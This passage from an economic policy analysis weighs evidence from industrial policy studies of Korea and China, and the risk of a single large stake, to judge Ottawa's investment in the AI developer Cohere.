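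Lane's results make it hard to argue that governments can never choose well. But Korea chose industries, several companies competed within most of them, and the technology was already in use abroad. A country can buy plans for a steel mill and hire engineers who have built one, while Cohere is trying to keep up with rivals whose methods are partly secret and change every few months. Lane measured industrial growth, not whether the Korean economy as a whole gained more than the policy cost.

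A favoured industry can grow while the country as a whole loses, as more recent work on China shows. International Monetary Fund economists Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimate in *Industrial Policy in China* that support for favoured sectors costs about 4% of national output a year, and that it lowers the productivity of the whole economy by about 1.2% by drawing workers and capital away from better uses. The productivity estimate depends on a model of how the economy would work without the policy, so it is less certain than a count of factories or exports. In Canada, the equivalent loss would come from Cohere hiring engineers away from companies that could have used them better.

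In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024) review this research and argue that many older studies found poor results because they compared supported and unsupported industries without properly accounting for how governments chose which to support. If a government helps industries with serious problems, its support will appear to cause slow growth. Newer studies, which use events like the Korean campaign to separate cause from effect, are generally more favourable. The three economists also treat poor information and political capture as real dangers, and discuss policies in which officials work closely with companies and revise their plans as they learn. Staged payments to Cohere could allow such revision if Ottawa can change or stop them.

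Government stakes in AI developers are too new for much comparable research to exist. GAO's 2026 audit of the American programme, for instance, could not measure results that will take years to appear.

### From an average to one company

Even a perfect study of average results would not predict how Cohere will do. Suppose each investment has a 30% chance of returning five times the money and a 70% chance of returning nothing. On average, the government gets back 1.5 times what it puts in, but if it makes only one investment, it has a 70% chance of losing everything. If it spreads the same amount equally over 20 companies whose results are independent, its chance of losing money overall falls to about 11%.

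Cohere is an established business, so its odds are surely better than these. But the venture capital studies cover thousands of companies, and are more useful for designing a fund than for buying one very large stake. The 20 companies would also be riskier than the calculation implies if they all sold AI, because a fall in demand could hurt them all at once.

Ottawa could make the Cohere investment easier to judge by naming comparison companies in advance, such as Mistral and other private developers that sell models for customers to run themselves. If Cohere's revenue, Canadian research staff and model quality all grew faster than theirs after October 2026, that would be weak evidence that the money helped, since the companies also differ in other ways. It would still be better evidence than a higher share price in a year when every AI company's shares had risen.
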